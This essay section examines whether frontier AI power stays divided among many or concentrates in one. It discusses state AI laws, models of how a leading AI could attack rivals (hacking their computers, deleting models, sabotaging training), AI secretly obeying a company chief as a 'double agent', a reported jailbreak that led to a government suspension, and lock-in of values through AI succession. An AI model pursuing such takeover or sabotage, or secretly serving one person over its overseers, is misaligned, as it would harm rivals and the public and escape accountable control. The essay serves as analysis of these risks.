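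New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is about 18 hours' revenue for a company at the threshold and about ten minutes' for one a hundred times as large. Bad publicity might cost such a company far more, but only if the public learns what happened.

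Neither law requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. This avoids the problem of separate permits, since no official can hold up a useful system until the company pays him, but it also means that no official has to decide whether a system is safe enough. If a company sends the same incident report to two states, each may assume the other has the staff to investigate it, much as the coders left the finished program to one another. Giving one agency the lead on each report would reduce that risk without taking away the other's power to act.

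Illinois goes furthest towards outside judgement. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. They will be most useful if auditors can examine whatever they choose, and if different firms audit different developers, so that one firm's blind spot doesn't affect every audit. Timing is a harder problem, because a company could build a model, use it internally and replace it between annual audits.

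## Whether either arrangement lasts

If one power soon overtakes the rest, the world loses whatever safety it gained from having many. An auditor who visits once a year can do little about a company that becomes stronger than its rivals, and perhaps its government, between visits. Rule by one may instead last too long, because people might never be able to replace a bad ruler.

### How one AI could pull ahead

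Whether a lead over other developers becomes a decisive strategic advantage depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, how long each round of improvement takes, and how long it takes to turn better AI into control over everyone else.

Suppose the runner-up follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. The leader's advantage then depends on how fast AI is improving:

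| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

The 4.7-month figure is AISI's February estimate for the length of cyber tasks AI can complete. It is only a rough guide to power, because an AI that can complete tasks 1.6 times as long doesn't necessarily have 1.6 times the power.

The table is also based on AI capability doubling at a steady pace. More generally, an AI with capability *A* might improve at a rate proportional to *A*ʳ. If *r* is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals, and the leader's capability stays the same multiple of its rival's. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and that multiple shrinks towards one. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and a lead of even a few weeks can become overwhelming.

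Nobody knows what *r* would be for AI that improves itself, but other research has had diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling because the industry kept adding researchers. An AI developer could add AI researchers much faster by running more copies of its model, but the copies would need chips and electricity, and new factories and power stations take years to build.

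A round of improvement is also still slow. If training a new model takes three to six months, a developer with a three-month lead can complete at most one round before its rival reaches the same point. AI could shorten a round by improving the tools and instructions around an existing model, which requires no new training, but nobody knows how far this can go.

On public evidence, no developer has pulled far ahead of the others. On 19 November, the blogger Zvi (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capability index and was three points behind on another. He also wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but that they might not. A developer could still have a larger lead in unreleased models.

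### Turning a lead into dominance

Even an AI with a large lead needs time to use it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two AIs that both want power. The leading AI starts to prepare an attack as soon as it is strong enough, and the other starts to prepare a defence when it reaches the same strength. The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the lag between the two AIs plus the time the other needs for its defence.

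Suppose the second AI is three months behind the leader and needs one month to prepare a defence. It is then safe after four months, so an attack that takes the leader three months to prepare succeeds and one that takes five fails. Because the second AI starts later, it has to prepare faster than the leader. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the leader wins however small the lag is.

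Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days. The probabilities they choose give at least a 92% chance that one AI ends up alone. They say nobody can yet assign precise values to these times, so this figure isn't a forecast. The simple model assumes that the AIs can't bargain and that a completed defence always works.

The fastest attack might be to break into a rival's computers. An AI could delete the rival's models, or introduce small faults that ruined their training without anyone noticing. Buying up the world's chips, hiring away a rival's staff or winning political influence would probably take longer than a few months. Good computer security therefore makes it more likely that several AIs survive. But security that protects a company from a misaligned AI also makes it harder for a well-behaved AI to attack a misaligned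 one.

Rivals could also combine. If the leader is twice as strong as each of three others, it can beat any one of them but not all three together. Great powers have often joined forces against the strongest. The last of the coalitions against France defeated Napoleon, more than twenty years after the first one formed. Rivals of an AI would have to notice the danger and agree on a response within the few months when they could still win.

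Without a coalition, one power could gradually come to dominate, because more resources bring faster growth, which brings more resources. Large companies and empires have usually lost some of this advantage to bureaucracy, corruption and infighting. Copies of one AI might work together with much less friction, so an AI organisation could keep growing well past the size at which a human one becomes inefficient.

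### Whether a company could outgrow its government

Cotra thinks that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, today's small gaps between companies would become enormous. She sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI becomes as good as human researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, because both AIs take equally long to become strong enough to fight. But faster progress could still favour the leader by making attacks quicker to prepare.

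Such a company could gain power in two ways. If it sold its AI to the government, the police and the army might come to depend on it, because nothing weaker could protect them from equally strong AI. Cotra writes that people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". If the AI secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, the government would be full of double agents. The company might instead keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

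Keeping several companies evenly matched would be one remedy, but Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their AI to obey the law rather than the company. They would also need internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly retraining it. An AI that puts the law first would still be only as safe as the law, which a government could change to suit itself.

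A reader of Cotra's essay thought it more likely that the government would take partial or full control of the AI companies before any of them outgrew the state. The president's officials might then decide what values the AI had and when each model came out. This would concentrate power in the state instead of a company.

### The shutdown of Fable

In June 2026, the US government intervened against a leading model, Fable 5, which Anthropic had released with the same underlying abilities as its restricted model Mythos 5 but more safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said that to comply it had to disable both models for every customer.

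The Commerce Department imposed the ban through export controls. Its letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It had tested the safeguards with the government and others for thousands of hours, and warned when it released Fable that no developer could prevent every jailbreak.

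The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up Mythos's full cyberattack abilities. The two accounts differ on how much the jailbreak exposed, which was the fact that mattered most.

The ban was brief. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies use Mythos in late June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. DW reports that one condition was that Anthropic proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

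The episode shows that a government can, within hours, stop a company from selling its best AI, even when the company disagrees. It is weaker evidence that a government could stop a company from seizing power. Anthropic chose to obey, and officials knew about Fable because it was on sale. The order did not bar American employees from using the models, so a similar order would do little to stop a few Americans who were secretly using an unreleased model to plan a coup.

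Intervention could also affect the balance between countries. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports the AI critic Gary Marcus's prediction that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law requiring a fair and transparent procedure based on technical facts. Without such a law, officials might use the power to punish a company they disliked, as some observers suspected they had done here.

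### A forecast of who might end up in control

Governments can restrain companies, but they can also be the ones that take over. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend.

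Heads of government are involved in more than half of this risk. In nonplus's view, the most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company total about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing strength and stop it. The difference supports the objection to Cotra's argument, though 8% is still a large risk for a catastrophe that might be permanent.

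nonplus estimated the probability of each route separately. The estimates combine direct guesses with the results of a simple model, but the inputs to the model are themselves guesses about more detailed questions, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Splitting a forecast into smaller parts makes it easier to see where people disagree, but small changes in the parts can have a large effect on the total. Suppose a route requires four steps, each with a 50% chance. Its probability is about 6%. If each step has a 60% chance instead, the probability is 13%.

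The 23% also applies only if both assumptions hold. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that, this case adds only about 12 percentage points to the overall chance of the outcome. The 23% leaves out rule by a misaligned AI, rule by an elite of several hundred people, and a gradual loss of human influence in which nobody ends up in charge.

A national takeover could lead to a global one. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought suggest that somebody who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in AI. Having many countries would offer little protection if one of them was far ahead and had weak checks on its leader.

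### Whether anyone could undo a single power

Most dictatorships eventually end or soften. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered what would prevent this. He observed that foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but that the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian from within after Stalin and Mao died. Succession is a weak point because a regime cannot be sure that its next leader will be as committed as the last. Someone who has spent decades rising through the party may privately doubt its doctrines or want a quieter life.

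If each new ruler has a 20% chance of being a reformer and rules for 25 years, the chance of getting at least one reformer is 59% after four successions, or a century, and almost 99% after twenty successions. A good ruler's heirs are no more predictable, so a benevolent dictatorship is hard to sustain for the same reason.

The other weak point is the example set by other countries, which Bostrom also expected a bad singleton to lack. This example can affect rulers as well as their subjects. Caplan thought the Soviet leadership lost confidence partly because it could see that other countries were richer and freer.

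Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5%. He put it at only 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if the number fell to one. These are personal guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his hope depends on people having other countries to compare with their own.

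*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how AI could remove both weak points. A human ruler eventually dies, and power passes to someone with different values. Because software does not have to age or die, a ruler could leave power to an AI that had learned his values in detail, and it could pass them on to its successors without losing information. If a successor's values began to drift, others could compare it with a stored original and restore it. AI officials and soldiers trained to serve the same values would have no reason to rebel.

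Redundancy would then protect the regime for the same reason it protects a reactor. Suppose the regime keeps ten copies of its instructions in different places, each with a 1% chance of damage every year, and replaces damaged copies at the end of the year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. Even over a billion years, the chance is about one in a hundred billion.

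Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution built this way could probably pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it was strong enough to defend itself. They assume that its builders have solved alignment. If the builders haven't, the copies could share a hidden flaw, and storing ten of them would preserve it. The founders' instructions might also be unclear in some situations, although the AI could consult a stored simulation of a founder's mind.

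Their conclusion is about what is possible, which may not be what the founders want. The founders could instead require the AI to hold elections or to give up power after fifty years, and it could follow those instructions just as faithfully. Several powers could likewise build AIs to enforce a treaty that none of them could break. The most dangerous moment is therefore when the founders choose the instructions, because a mistake that would once have lasted for a reign could last as long as civilisation.

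People could also lose the ability to change course without any ruler taking it from them, and then there would be no dictator whose death could start a reform. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a gradual loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, because the economy, the state and culture would each weaken people's ability to repair the others.

Settling space might lock in the division of power for even longer. If a settled star system is much easier to defend than to attack, the first to arrive could keep it indefinitely. Several powers that set out together might each keep their share forever. But one power that prevented the rest from launching could gain nearly everything without destroying them on Earth. Both outcomes are speculative, though rapid industrial growth after superintelligence could make them possible much sooner.

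### The number of great powers and war

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect many superintelligences to be safer for people than one, because at least some would probably be aligned. They make an exception for AIs that keep fighting each other, since people might die as bystanders. The closest historical evidence on how often powerful rivals fight comes from the great powers, and international relations scholars have argued about it for more than sixty years.

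In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), Kenneth Waltz argued that two great powers are safer than several. He reasoned that each knows its main opponent and watches it closely, and that neither depends on allies who might desert it or drag it into a war. In 1914, by contrast, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly because it feared losing its only reliable ally, and the other great powers soon joined the war.

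Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* argues that when there are more powers, each can give less attention to any one rival, so a quarrel is less likely to escalate. An arms build-up is also less alarming to a rival when only part of it seems aimed at them, whereas between two powers all of it threatens the other side.

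More powers also make more pairs that could fight: two powers form one pair, and five form ten. If each of five powers divides its attention equally, each rival gets a quarter of it. If the risk of war between a pair falls in proportion, to a quarter, the total risk is still about 2.5 times as high as with two powers. If the risk instead depends on the product of both sides' attention, it falls to a sixteenth for each pair, and the total is about 0.6 times as high. Whether five powers are safer than two therefore depends on how attention affects risk, which would have to be measured. Deutsch and Singer accepted that a multipolar system tends to destroy itself in the long run as it loses members, but they expected a tight bipolar system to be even less stable.

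After the Soviet Union collapsed, scholars asked the same question about a world with one superpower. This world was "unipolar" in a looser sense, since the United States could not overrule everybody else. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead was too large for any state to challenge, which removed the struggle for first place that had caused many of the worst wars. He also expected the arrangement to last, because potential challengers had neighbours who would fear them more than they feared a distant America.

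Nuno Monteiro disputed the claim about peace in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He accepted that great powers could not fight each other when there was only one, but argued that the superpower would often fight weaker states. A small state with no great power to protect it has reason to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the superpower has reason to stop it. Monteiro compared three periods, counting each year of each great power separately:

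| Period | Share of great-power years spent at war | Yearly rate of new wars |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 18% | 4.2% |
| Two, 1946–1989 | 16% | 3.4% |
| One, 1990–2011 | 59% | 18.2% |

The last row describes a single country over 22 years. The United States was at war in 13 of those years and began four wars, against Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq again in 2003. If every year had the same independent chance of a new war, four in 22 years would be compatible with an annual chance of about 5% to 40%. The wars may also reflect American politics, or the attacks of 11 September, more than the number of great powers.

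Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, because wars were frequent in the unipolar period but none was between great powers. The two world wars broke out among several great powers and killed more than 70 million people. For someone worried about catastrophe, one such war matters more than many smaller ones, so Monteiro's percentages are a poor measure of that danger.

A more serious problem is that these two centuries contain only three cases, one of each kind. Other things changed along with the number of powers. The United States built and used the first nuclear weapons in 1945, just before the bipolar period began, so nobody can tell how much of the peace between the superpowers came from there being two of them and how much came from the bomb. The wars within a period were not independent either, since the Second World War grew partly out of the First.

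Researchers can get more data by measuring how concentrated military and industrial strength was from year to year, as Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey did for 1820 to 1965 in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972). In the nineteenth century, the major powers fought less when strength was more evenly spread, but in the twentieth they fought less when it was more concentrated. Because the pattern reversed, it gives little guidance about powers that might not be human.

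The long peace of the Cold War is weaker evidence for the stability of divided power than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 64% chance of getting through those 44 years without one.
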